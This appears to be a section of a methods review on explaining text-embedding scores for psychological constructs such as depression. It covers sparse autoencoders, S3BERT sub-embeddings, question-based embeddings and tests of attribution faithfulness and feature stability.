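A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a short list of active features, drawn from a much larger set, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, use this version for an embedding $x$:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)),\,k\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

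The vector $z$ has one entry per feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column $w_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ is a learned vector that all reconstructions share. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second takes the features that never become active and trains them to predict the error that the active ones leave. An older design replaces the TopK step with a penalty $\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$ added to the reconstruction error, but the penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large.

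Shin and Kim set $W_{\text{enc}}$ to the transpose of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so a feature's activation is the dot product of its direction with $x-b$, unless ReLU or TopK sets it to zero. In the example with three concepts, if $b$ is zero and $k$ is 2, the misleading embedding (−1, 0) gives −1 for sadness, which ReLU sets to zero, and .5 each for sleep and work. These are the right features, but the reconstruction, (−.5, 0), is only half as long as the embedding.

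The loss rewards having few active features and has no term for meaning, but researchers have found that features learned this way often correspond to something a person can name.

Shin and Kim trained their autoencoder on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences embedded with E5, a widely used open encoder. The autoencoder represented each 1,024-coordinate embedding with 32 active features out of 12,288, and its reconstructions explained 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings. Shin and Kim also report that the feature directions are nearly at right angles to one another, with an average absolute cosine of .041. They take this as confirmation that the features are independent in meaning, but random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about .025, so the low value mostly reflects the number of dimensions.

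Park and colleagues trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on SimLM embeddings of 8.8 million web passages and half a million search queries. They varied the number of active features and repeated the intruder test, this time with passages that strongly activated a feature. The search score measures how high the right passage ranks. The original embeddings scored .411.

| Active features per text (average) | Variance not reproduced | Search score with rebuilt embeddings | Intruders found |
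|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19% | .328 | 86% |
| 48 | 16% | .338 | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | .347 | 81% |
| 128 | 11% | .371 | 76% |

All four versions were far more readable than the raw coordinates, but those that preserved more of the embedding were less readable. Someone explaining a depression score has to choose between features that are easy to name and features that account for most of the score.

Such training also needs far more text than a clinical study like Plank and colleagues', with 601 patients, can provide, so a psychologist would have to use a dictionary of features learned from other text. That may work fairly well. When Park and colleagues applied their autoencoders to two medical collections they hadn't trained on, the rebuilt embeddings kept 84% to 94% of the original search score. But the researchers warn that autoencoders are known to find an incomplete set of features, which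 depends on the training data. An encyclopedia contains few first-person accounts of despair, so a dictionary learned from one may have no feature for despair.

### What the labels are based on

At first, a feature has only a number, such as 7,400, and researchers name it based on the texts that activate it. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the 30 passages that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a description of up to eight words. Shin and Kim used the top sentences in the same way but told the model to answer "Unlabelable" if the sentences had no clear common theme. They selected features with distinct directions and report coherent labels for most of those they tried.

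A label written from a feature's strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which decomposed OpenAI embeddings of scientific abstracts, includes a check for this. A language model uses the label to predict whether an abstract activates the feature, with a confidence from −1 to 1. Its predictions will be poor if the label only describes the strongest examples.

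Some of Shin and Kim's features are very specific, such as one for the critical reception of films and albums. Others follow the spelling of a word more than its meaning. One responds to "Ajax" whether it is a football club, a warship or a hero of the Trojan War, and another groups Rosetta, a translation program, with a school called Rosemont Elementary. Park and colleagues found a feature that GPT-4.1 mini described as "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts". A similar feature for "down" would group "feeling down" with "sat down", so it would explain a depression score badly even if its label were accurate. But features can also connect different wordings. One about the anatomy of the uterus matched a question about the "womb" to a passage that used only the word "uterus".

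Labels can also come from a list that researchers write beforehand. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on representations of people's videos and links its features to behaviours such as monotonous speech and social withdrawal, using text embeddings of their descriptions. Every behaviour on the list is related to depression, so a feature that responded to bad lighting could at best be matched to the closest of these behaviours. Labels chosen this way therefore can't reveal a nuisance attribute that is missing from the list.

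Park and colleagues tested whether the labels help people by recruiting six graduate students in machine learning. Given only the labels and strengths of a passage's features, the students picked that passage out of ten 94% of the time. In a second task, they saw a query, two passages and the active features of all three, and predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases, but the task had no comparison group without the labels, and people can often guess a search engine's ranking from the passages alone. The students were still right 92% of the time when SimLM had ranked an official answer below a passage not marked as correct. This is the best evidence that the labels help, because judging by relevance would usually give the wrong prediction in those cases.

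### From features to a score

Once an autoencoder has been fitted, splitting a construct score into features takes one line of algebra. Writing $r(t)$ for the reconstruction error of text $t$ and $c$ for the construct direction,

$$c\cdot e(t)=c\cdot b+\sum_j z_j(t)\,(c\cdot w_j)+c\cdot r(t)$$

Each feature contributes its activation multiplied by how far its direction points along the construct. The sum is exact because its last term contains everything the features miss.

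Suppose a patient's text has a score of .60. The constant contributes .10, a feature for hopelessness .20, one for sleep problems .15, and one for first-person storytelling .20, while the error subtracts .05. Storytelling contributes as much as hopelessness, which suggests that the score depends on how the patient writes. A published list might leave the storytelling feature out. Park and colleagues multiply activations by a weight that is larger for rare features, because common ones tend to be abstract. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, this raised a feature for financial benchmarks of that decade from .90 to 5.80 and reduced one for definitions from 4.94 to zero. The weighted list describes the passage's topic better, but its values no longer add up to any score that SimLM computes.

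The error term needs watching, because an autoencoder learns to reproduce variance and a construct may account for little of it. If depression made up 2% of the variance in a set of embeddings, the features could miss it entirely and still explain 98%. The overall figure of 92.6% therefore doesn't show how much of a depression score the features would explain. Researchers can calculate that directly. If $s$ is the score across many texts,

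$$\operatorname{Var}(s)=\sum_j(c\cdot w_j)\operatorname{Cov}(z_j,s)+\operatorname{Cov}(c\cdot r,\,s)$$

The last term, divided by the variance of $s$, is the share of the score's variation across texts that the features do not explain. If that share were 40%, a list of the top ten features would explain the score poorly, however readable their labels were.

Similarities between two texts are more complicated, because every active feature of one text can interact with every active feature of the other, just as tokens do. With 32 active features on each side there are 1,024 pairs, at most 32 of which match a feature with itself. The products of the other pairs would be zero if all feature directions were exactly perpendicular, but the directions are only roughly perpendicular, and many small products can add up. Explanations that list only shared features leave out these products, but they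 can still be informative. For example, SimLM failed on the query "which pathogen depends on living cells". The passage it ranked near the top shared a feature about the immune system with the query. The correct passage, about viruses, activated a feature for needing a host cell, which the query's embedding did not activate. *Xetrieval* (2026) trains one dictionary on both queries and documents so that the same features describe both. A psychologist could do the same with questionnaire items and patients' texts, which differ greatly in style.

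Researchers can also test what a feature contributes by removing it. Shin and Kim set one feature to zero, rebuilt the embedding and searched again. When they switched off a feature for industrial safety, a query about safety guidelines for machine operators returned more sentences about rules in general, and the former top result fell to ninth place. The same edit could show how much a depression score changes without a feature for, say, beds. But removing a feature doesn't necessarily remove the concept. After Shin and Kim switched off the feature for jumping in a query about an Olympic long-jump record, a sentence about the long-jump record holder Mike Powell was still among the top five results. They also seem to have compared the edited reconstruction with the original embedding, so part of the change may come from reconstruction error. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited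 one would avoid this.

### Sub-embeddings for negation and roles

*SBERT studies Meaning Representations* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) describes S3BERT, a model that reserves parts of its embedding for aspects of meaning chosen before training, rather than found afterwards. S3BERT starts from a Sentence-BERT encoder whose embeddings have 384 coordinates. It assigns 16 coordinates to each of 15 aspects, including negation, quantifiers and semantic roles (who does what to whom), and leaves the other 144 as a residual for everything else.

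The training targets come from a parser that converts a sentence into a graph of its events, participants and relations. Comparing the graphs of two sentences gives a similarity $M_k$ for each aspect $k$. If $F_k$ and $F'_k$ are the corresponding sub-embeddings, training minimises

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(M_k-\beta_k\cos(F_k,F'_k)\big)^2+\big(\cos_{\text{old}}-\cos_{\text{new}}\big)^2$$

where $\beta_k$ is a learned scaling factor. The first part makes each sub-embedding imitate its graph measure. The second keeps the overall similarity of the two sentences close to what the original encoder gave. The parser is needed only for training, on 1.5 million sentence pairs, and S3BERT is afterwards as fast as the encoder it started from.

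The split embedding also matches human similarity ratings about as well as the original. On two benchmarks, rank correlations went from .831 to .837 and from .789 to .791. Without the second part of the loss, they fell to .517 and .581, so that part is needed to preserve accuracy. The sub-embeddings also capture some distinctions better than the ordinary cosine does. Agreement with the graph measure rose from −.02 to .33 for negation, from .12 to .75 for quantifiers and from .48 to .61 for semantic roles. A sub-embedding for roles could help distinguish "I shouted at my father" from "My father shouted at me", although an agreement of .61 leaves plenty of room for error.

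S3BERT is more useful for explaining failures than for fixing them. It gives "The man likes cheese" and "the man doesn't like cheese" a negation similarity of −.30, but their overall similarity is still moderately high. Negation takes up only 16 of the 384 coordinates. If all coordinates are about equally large, those 16 contribute 4% of the overall cosine's weight, so a drop in the negation similarity from 1 to −.30 lowers the overall cosine by only about .05. S3BERT is also trained to preserve the original similarities, including those that didn't reflect negation.

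The residual is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a complete explanation. On one of the benchmarks, similarity computed from its 144 unnamed coordinates had a rank correlation of .993 with S3BERT's overall similarity. The named aspects were hardly needed to reproduce the model's ranking of sentence pairs, so they can't be said to account for it.

Opitz and colleagues' overview of the field points out a further drawback for psychological constructs. The coordinates of a sub-embedding mean nothing by themselves, and only the similarity between two texts can be interpreted. S3BERT can show that two sentences differ in negation, but none of its 16 negation coordinates indicates whether a single sentence is negated. A psychologist could define a new aspect for depression and train a sub-embedding to match people's questionnaire scores, but a single text's position in it would be no easier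 to interpret than an ordinary embedding.

### Embeddings made of answers

In a question-based embedding, every coordinate is the answer to a yes/no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The similarity of two texts then reduces to counting. If text A has $n_A$ yeses, text B has $n_B$ and they share $n_{AB}$, their cosine is

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}$$

and the shared questions are the explanation. There is no error term and no residual.

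The difficulty is finding good questions. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method by Sun and colleagues. Oda's team sorts 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, splits each cluster into five, and repeats the split twice more, which gives four levels of clusters. For each cluster, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) reads some texts from inside and some from outside, then writes ten questions that should get a yes only for the texts inside. After near-duplicates are removed, each level has between 213 and 13,914 questions. The table shows average scores on three kinds of task for the four levels, two ordinary embedding models and simple word counts. Higher scores are better.

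| Embedding | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE (ordinary) | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| OpenAI (ordinary) | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 861 questions | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 213 questions | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Word counts | 56.2 | 10.6 | 24.0 |

Readable embeddings do slightly worse on sentence similarity and much worse on search, where even the largest set of questions scored below BM25 keyword matching (43.2). Search often depends on a particular name or number, which general questions don't cover. A measure of depression has to place people along one dimension, which is closer to the similarity task, but this table doesn't show how accurate such a measure would be.

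Reading 3,462 answers is impractical, so Oda and colleagues link each question to a more general one on the level above. A person can then use the general questions to see what two texts share. For most pairs of levels, over 67% of the specific questions imply the general ones they are linked to, according to a language model trained to judge this. The remaining links can be misleading. One of their examples links "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" to "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A text about depression could get a yes to the first question but should often get a no to the second.

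The answers are also less transparent than they look. Asking a language model thousands of questions about every text would be expensive, so Oda and colleagues train a tiny network for each question, using GPT-4o-mini's answers for 100 texts. The network's input is an ordinary embedding of the text, not the text itself, and eight hidden units convert that embedding into the probability of a yes. Each coordinate of the readable embedding is therefore a prediction from an unreadable one, and if the ordinary embedding doesn't distinguish a symptom from its denial, the answer may not either. Performance was best when a probability as low as .3 counted as a yes, which means some answers are recorded as yes even though the network gave no a higher probability. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that low thresholds may produce answers a human reader would reject.

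### Finding unknown concepts and measuring known ones

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is because the autoencoders are good at discovering concepts nobody had thought of, but less good at detecting or controlling concepts a researcher can already name.

The negative results come mostly from two large evaluations of features learned inside language models. One covers 113 classification tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the model's own representations, even when labelled examples were scarce or noisy. In the other evaluation, which covers 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the autoencoder, including logistic regression and asking a language model directly. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made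 research on autoencoders a lower priority. Peng and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the failures. The features are computed from the original representation and lose some of its information, so a regression on the full embedding has all the information available to a regression on the features.

The positive results come from tasks whose goal is to find a concept. Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on text embeddings and selected the features that predicted an outcome, such as how many readers clicked on a headline. A language model then labeled those features. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model for ideas, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

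A feature's errors also matter less in discovery than in measurement. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can have people or a language model mark which headlines mention protests, then test the claim without the feature. The feature can miss half of those headlines and still suggest the right hypothesis, but if it were used as the measure, every miss would be a measurement error. Peng and colleagues don't treat the division as absolute, and they cite newer work in which autoencoders do better on known concepts.

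Depression is a known concept, so if Peng and colleagues are right, psychologists shouldn't expect a "depression feature" to measure it better than ridge regression on the full embedding. They would also have to validate the feature from the beginning, like any other score. But they often don't know which nuisance attributes affect the scores they already have, and finding those attributes is a discovery problem. They could split an existing score into features, label the ones that contribute most, and look for any that aren't part of depression. One autoencoder trained on US Congress speeches learned a feature for "Phrases emphasizing negation or absence". If a similar feature contributed heavily to Plank and colleagues' anchored score, that would support the suspicion that their absence items introduce negation as a nuisance attribute.

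Like a word in a word cloud, a feature can correlate with a score without contributing to it. Selecting features by how well they predict the results of a depression questionnaire, as in Movva and colleagues' method, shows how depressed people's texts differ, not which features contribute to the score. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts that selection to account for attributes the researcher specifies. If the researcher specified gender, a feature would have to predict depression beyond what gender already predicts. This helps only with nuisance attributes that the researcher has thought of and recorded.

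Unexpected pairings of concepts can also be a warning. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for features with largely unrelated labels that often occur in the same texts. To test this, they hid ten texts with artificial pairings, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 others. Their method found the pairings, while a language model given the texts in batches found them only on some attempts. In real internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. In a clinical sample, the same search might show that talk of hopelessness tends to come with talk of childcare, which would be a reason to check whether a score depends on gender. But the paper's features come from Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model used only to process the texts, so they describe the texts and can't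 show what a separate sentence encoder does with them.

These results are also more trustworthy if a feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained and responds to all the texts its label describes.

### Questions written from a definition

Question-based embeddings suit a named construct better, because researchers don't have to take their questions from clusters of web text. A psychologist could write one question for each symptom in the definition of depression, such as "Does the writer describe having lost interest in things they used to enjoy?" Experts could check before data collection whether the questions cover sleep, appetite and interest, as they would with a new questionnaire. A list of 21 questions for Plank and colleagues' 601 patients requires 12,621 answers, few enough for a large language model to answer them all by reading the texts itself, without the tiny networks.

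The validity of such a score depends on the questions and on the model that answers them. "Is the writer depressed?" is a poor question because it leaves the definition of depression to the model, which may rely on anything correlated with depression in its training data, including gender. The question about lost interest leaves less room for this, but the model still has to distinguish a writer who reports the symptom from one who is describing a friend, quoting a song or denying the symptom. A yes is also no easier to trace to particular words than a cosine similarity is. Requiring the model to quote the passage it relied on helps, but that passage might not be what produced the answer.

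However, the answers are easier to check than an autoencoder's features, because people can answer the same questions. If clinicians read a sample of the texts, researchers can count how often the model's answers differ from theirs on each symptom, and whether it wrongly answers yes more often for women than for men. A high error rate on one question would show which part of the score to distrust. Even if the answers were correct, researchers would need the usual evidence of construct validity.

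## How are explanations of embedding scores tested, and when do they fail?

Clinicians can read a text to check whether it mentions lost interest, but reading won't tell them whether a highlighted phrase produced the encoder's score, because the encoder may have responded to something no reader would pick. An explanation can therefore be readable and persuasive without reflecting the model's computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reflects that computation, from plausibility, which is how sensible it looks to people, and utility, which is whether it helps them do something.

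An explanation can also look wrong but be correct. If an encoder gives a text a high depression score partly because of "getting up" and a full stop, an explanation that highlights them looks silly but accurately describes the model. Clinicians asked to pick the most convincing explanation would favour the one closest to their own reasoning, which would tend to hide nuisance attributes like these. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to involve the model.

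### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real encoder's score, so Vasileiou and Eberle fine-tuned a BERT encoder on their own task, in which the similarity of two sentences is the number of nouns they share. On new sentence pairs, the encoder's scores had a rank correlation of .89 with the true counts. A correct explanation of these scores should credit only the pairs of identical nouns, so they measured the cosine similarity between each method's token-pair attributions and that ideal pattern.

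BiLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network, reached an average cosine of .81. Matching the final token vectors reached .67, because it marked identical words of every kind. Hessian × Product, the gradient-based baseline, was more selective about nouns but gave many pairs negative values, and reached .62. If a method marked all the correct pairs and some wrong ones, all equally strongly, a cosine of .81 would mean about one wrong pair for every two correct ones, and .62 would mean about three.

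The ideal pattern describes the task, but the encoder may solve the task differently. For example, it might detect a noun partly from the article before it, and an explanation that credited "the" would then be correct but score lower. Counting shared nouns is also among the easiest similarity tasks, with no paraphrase or negation. The result is good evidence that BiLRP finds word matches better than the two simpler methods, but weak evidence that it can explain why "can't see the point" resembles a questionnaire item about pessimism. A more relevant test for psychologists would train an encoder to count the symptoms a writer affirms and ignore those the writer denies, then check whether the explanations credit "not".

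### Adding the words back

Perturbation tests work on ordinary encoders. Vasileiou and Eberle ranked the tokens of a sentence by relevance, then added them to an empty input from most to least relevant. After each step they measured the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of the partial and full sentences. A good ranking should make this distance fall quickly. It fell fastest when BiLRP produced the ranking, on all the models and datasets they tried.

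This test can give the encoder unnatural text. Rebuilding "I'm not depressed, just tired" might pass through "depressed" and "depressed tired". Encoders are trained mostly on complete sentences, so the distance reflects both the missing words and the effect of garbled input on the encoder. Adding words back in random order as a comparison helps, since those fragments are garbled too, but it isn't a perfect control because the fragments differ. Removing whole sentences from a paragraph would leave more natural text.

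I would worry more about the choice of distance — or rather, anyone explaining a similarity score should.

The distance measures how much of the embedding the chosen words recover, which can differ from how much of the score they explain. In the earlier toy example, text A has word vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the other text's embedding is (1, 0). A's first word accounts for the whole dot product of 1, so a correct explanation ranks it first. But adding that word first gives (1, 0), which is a distance of 2 from A's full embedding of (1, 2), whereas adding the irrelevant second word first leaves a distance of 1. The test would therefore rate the wrong ranking as better. For a depression score, researchers should track the score itself as they add the words back.

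### Attributions that add up

Completeness is easier to check because it requires only that the attributions sum to the score. Integrated Jacobians meet it only approximately, with an error that depends on the number of points used on the line between the reference and the text. Möller and colleagues measured this error for two adjusted encoders of equal depth.

| Encoder | Attributions to | Points on the line | Average error of the sum |
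|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | Layer 9 | 50 | .005 |
| MPNet | Layer 7 | 1,000 | .002 |
| MPNet | Layers nearer the input | 2,500 | Not yet converging |
| RoBERTa | Input words | 2,500 | .01 |

For comparison, the similarity score in one example was .82. Psychologists would most like to have attributions to the input words, but these were accurate only for RoBERTa. The adjustment the method requires also reduced RoBERTa's performance the most. The correlation between its cosines and human similarity ratings fell from .861 to .777, a much larger drop than MPNet's.

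A small error shows that the integral has been approximated well enough for the total to come out right, but the individual attributions can still be wrong because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum. A method can even be complete without using the encoder's workings at all. If two texts of 12 tokens each have a similarity of .82, giving each of the 144 token pairs an equal share of about .0057 produces attributions that sum exactly to .82.

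Möller and colleagues prove that their attributions sum to the model's score. On that basis they call the attributions "provably correct" and conclude that they faithfully show what matters to the model's output, but the proof covers only the sum. Integrated Jacobians have an advantage over the even split because they come from the encoder's derivatives, so a token to which the encoder never responds gets zero. But many different sets of attributions sum to the score and give such tokens zero.

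Suppose a score rises by 1 if a text contains both "hardly" and "sleep", and doesn't change if it contains only one of them. If $h$ and $s$ measure how far each word is present, from 0 to 1, the increase is $h\cdot s$. Moving from a blank text to the full one along a straight line, with $h$ and $s$ rising together, gives each word a credit of .5. Adding "sleep" first and "hardly" second gives "hardly" the whole 1. Both attributions are complete, in that the credits add up to the total increase. The straight line is a sensible convention because it treats the words alike, but the encoder's computation doesn't determine which path to use.

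The choice of reference matters just as much. If the reference is "I sleep" instead of a blank, "hardly" again receives the whole attribution, because "sleep" is in both texts. This correctly explains why "I hardly sleep" scores higher than "I sleep", which is a different question from how it compares with a blank. A psychologist might prefer an ordinary account of a good week to padding tokens as the reference, since the explanation would then concern what sets the patient's text apart from that account.

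BiLRP needs no reference text, but the encoder's bias terms keep its sums from being exact.

### Why a short list of words can mislead

Even accurate attributions can mislead when only the largest are shown. Möller's group found that the largest 5% of token pairs add up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. One standard deviation either side of that average runs from −56% to 210% of the score. Two texts of 12 tokens each have 144 token pairs, so the largest 5% is about seven pairs, and their sum may be twice the score or have the wrong sign.

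Part of this spread probably comes from expressing the discrepancy as a percentage of the score. When two sentences are dissimilar, the score is close to zero, so even a small discrepancy is a large percentage. But a stable account needed 78% of the pairs (about 112 of 144), which suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few odd cases. Möller and colleagues needed 92% (about 132) to bring the standard deviation below 2%, and both counts are far too many pairs to read.

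Anyone who publishes a short list of pairs can at least report the total contributions of the listed and omitted pairs. They can also sum the attributions within phrases or sentences, which keeps the whole score but hides any cancellation inside a phrase.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Completeness can even be a drawback when combined with linearity, which means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that any attribution method with both properties can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

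This can happen in a model with a single input. Suppose the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 3. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 2 over that range. Model B's output rises from 0 to 4 as the input goes from 0 to 2, then falls to 2 when the input reaches 3. With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the outputs at 3 and at 0, which is 2 for both models. But lowering the input slightly from 3 lowers A's output and raises B's, so a reader can't predict the direction of the change from the attribution alone.

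The theorem assumes that the class of models includes curves like B, as neural networks easily do, and that the reference lies outside the region the question is about. With a reference of 2.9, by contrast, the attributions would be .07 for A and −.2 for B, and their signs would give the right answer. A sequence of padding tokens is far from any small change in wording, so using it as the reference does not guarantee correct signs.

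This result describes the worst case, and a particular encoder may behave more like A. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found near-random performance in experiments, where plain gradients sometimes did better. It is less clear whether the theorem covers BiLRP, whose attributions depend on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes.

They recommend instead defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly, which suits embedding scores well. To find out whether "most days" matters in "Most days I can't see the point of getting up", a researcher can replace it with "some days" or "most weeks" and compute the score again. Each version takes one pass through the encoder, and the edited sentences are ordinary English.

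*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that giving each feature its own number fails even for extremely simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. The "hardly sleep" example is similar, because no division of the score between the two words shows that neither has any effect alone. The paper proposes attributing the score to groups of features instead, and phrases are natural groups in a text.

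Refitting a model can change an explanation too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, a ranking of their importance cannot be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models, and include every feature. Suppose one well-fitting model relies more on "sad" than on "tired", and another does the opposite. A stable ranking has to give both models the same order, so it is wrong about one of them unless it ranks the two words equally. The paper also found rankings that changed with retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets.

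Explanations of item-centroid and anchored scores don't have this problem, because the encoder stays the same from one study to the next. Explanations of supervised scores do, because a regression fitted to new participants may shift weight between correlated coordinates. Caraker's group averages the attributions of 25 or more retrained models, which makes reversals rare but means reporting some ties. If the models are linear regressions on embeddings, the averaged attributions are exactly those of a single score that uses the average weights, so researchers can adopt that score and explain it exactly.

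### Faithful to the score, unrelated to the construct

A faithful attribution can still lead readers to conclude wrongly that a feature is related to the construct. In the earlier example with two coordinates, a regression measured hopelessness perfectly by subtracting talk about work, which had no relation to hopelessness. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that many popular methods, including LRP, integrated gradients and SHAP, assign importance to suppressors.

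Such an attribution describes the model correctly, as the regression weights do, but it would be a mistake to read the suppressor as a sign of hopelessness. Perturbation tests won't reveal this mistake, because changing the suppressor alone changes the score as the explanation predicts. The article lists pixel flipping, the equivalent test for images, among the procedures that assign importance to suppressors.

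### Criteria that disagree

Researchers have proposed many criteria for faithfulness, and an explanation that does well on one may do badly on another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that three common criteria can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Sufficiency measures whether the score stays about the same when only the highlighted words are kept. Comprehensiveness measures whether the score falls when those words are deleted. Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score when the input is perturbed in various ways.

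Suppose a text says "always sad and miserable", and the encoder gives its fragments these (invented) scores.

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| always, sad, miserable | .80 |
| always, miserable | .75 |
| always, sad | .75 |
| sad, miserable | .50 |
| sad | .45 |
| always | .20 |

One explanation highlights "sad" and another highlights "always". The sufficiency test ranks "sad" higher, because it keeps a score of .45 by itself, compared with .20 for "always". The comprehensiveness test ranks "always" higher, because deleting it lowers the score by .30, while deleting "sad" lowers it by only .05. The text also contains "miserable", which means nearly the same as "sad", so deleting just one of the two changes the score little.

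Which explanation does better on infidelity depends on how many words the tester deletes at a time. Deleting "sad" or "miserable" alone lowers the score by .05, but deleting both lowers it by .60. Attributions of .05 for each word predict the single deletions perfectly, but they predict a drop of only .10 when both words are deleted. Attributions of .30 each predict the double deletion perfectly and the single ones badly.

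Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation can make several different claims about a model. They argue that the criterion must depend on how people will use the explanation. This seems right. A clinician who wants to know which passages would be enough to raise concern needs sufficiency. A researcher who suspects that talk about beds inflates the scores needs comprehensiveness, preferably tested by deleting all mentions of beds together.

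Their criteria also assume that a higher score supports the output being explained, as with the probability of a predicted category. With depression scores, researchers also have to say whether they are explaining why the score is high, why it is low, or why it differs from some average. For example, if a text scores low partly because it contains "rested", deleting that word should raise the score. A test that counts only drops as successes would then wrongly fail an explanation that correctly identified the word.

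### Do sparse features mean what their labels say?

Deleting a sparse feature barely tests an explanation of an embedding score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a way to edit one feature while leaving the reconstruction error in place. If a researcher removes feature $j$ from an embedding this way, the embedding's dot product with a construct direction falls by $z_j(c\cdot w_j)$. The decomposition had already assigned that contribution to the feature, so the prediction can't fail. The feature's label may still be wrong, and another autoencoder may not find the same feature.

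A label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly doesn't show how often similar texts fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this for features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They showed another language model 15 examples that activated a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that looked easy to interpret, 82 were activated by at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were activated by at most a fifth.

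The new texts did not cause the failures. People who didn't know which texts were new judged 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. The 6% figure leaves out rare features and those that stopped responding when Tian and colleagues shortened the examples. The excluded features made up 79% of the autoencoder they studied, and their sensitivity is unknown.

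One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a text about algebra may activate an algebra feature but not a mathematics feature. Likewise, a sadness feature might stay inactive when a patient writes about grief. The feature contributions would still add up to the patient's depression score, but a contribution of zero from the sadness feature wouldn't mean that the text expresses no sadness.

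An autoencoder's features can change when it is retrained, so they may not be properties of the model being explained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with the TopK step, the kind Shin and Kim used, depended more on the starting values than an older design did.

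Results for text embeddings are more encouraging. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders of many sizes on two large embedding models. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,000 features. Pairs of autoencoders trained on texts from different sources shared 26% to 59% of their features. In most comparisons across sources, no principal components matched, and the share that did never exceeded 15%.

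The two sets of figures are compatible because a small autoencoder has room only for common concepts, while most of the features in a large one are rare. Peng and colleagues offer a theory of why common concepts should recur. If an autoencoder used a single feature for "insomnia and work stress", it would need another feature to cancel the work stress whenever someone slept badly for a different reason, so two separate features describe the texts more efficiently. Under the theory's assumptions, larger autoencoders recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. Separating two concepts requires training texts that contain each one without the other. If everyone in a clinical sample who mentioned insomnia also mentioned work stress, no autoencoder could separate the two.

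The theory also predicts that broad features lost as autoencoders grow will return in still larger ones, and the study that proposed it found instances of this. But Tian and colleagues found that features in larger autoencoders respond less reliably on average. A larger autoencoder may therefore have features for both "sadness" and "grief" and still fail to activate "sadness" when it should. The two studies examined different kinds of models, so it isn't yet known whether embedding features have the same weakness.

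Features that don't recur seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a newly trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the useful signal, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. As a group, the unstable features still reflected something reproducible, because different autoencoders divided the same small region of the space in different ways. For example, one autoencoder might split a contribution of .30 to a depression score into .20 and .10, and another into .05 and .25. Only the total would then be a finding about the embedding, since the split varies from one training run to the next.

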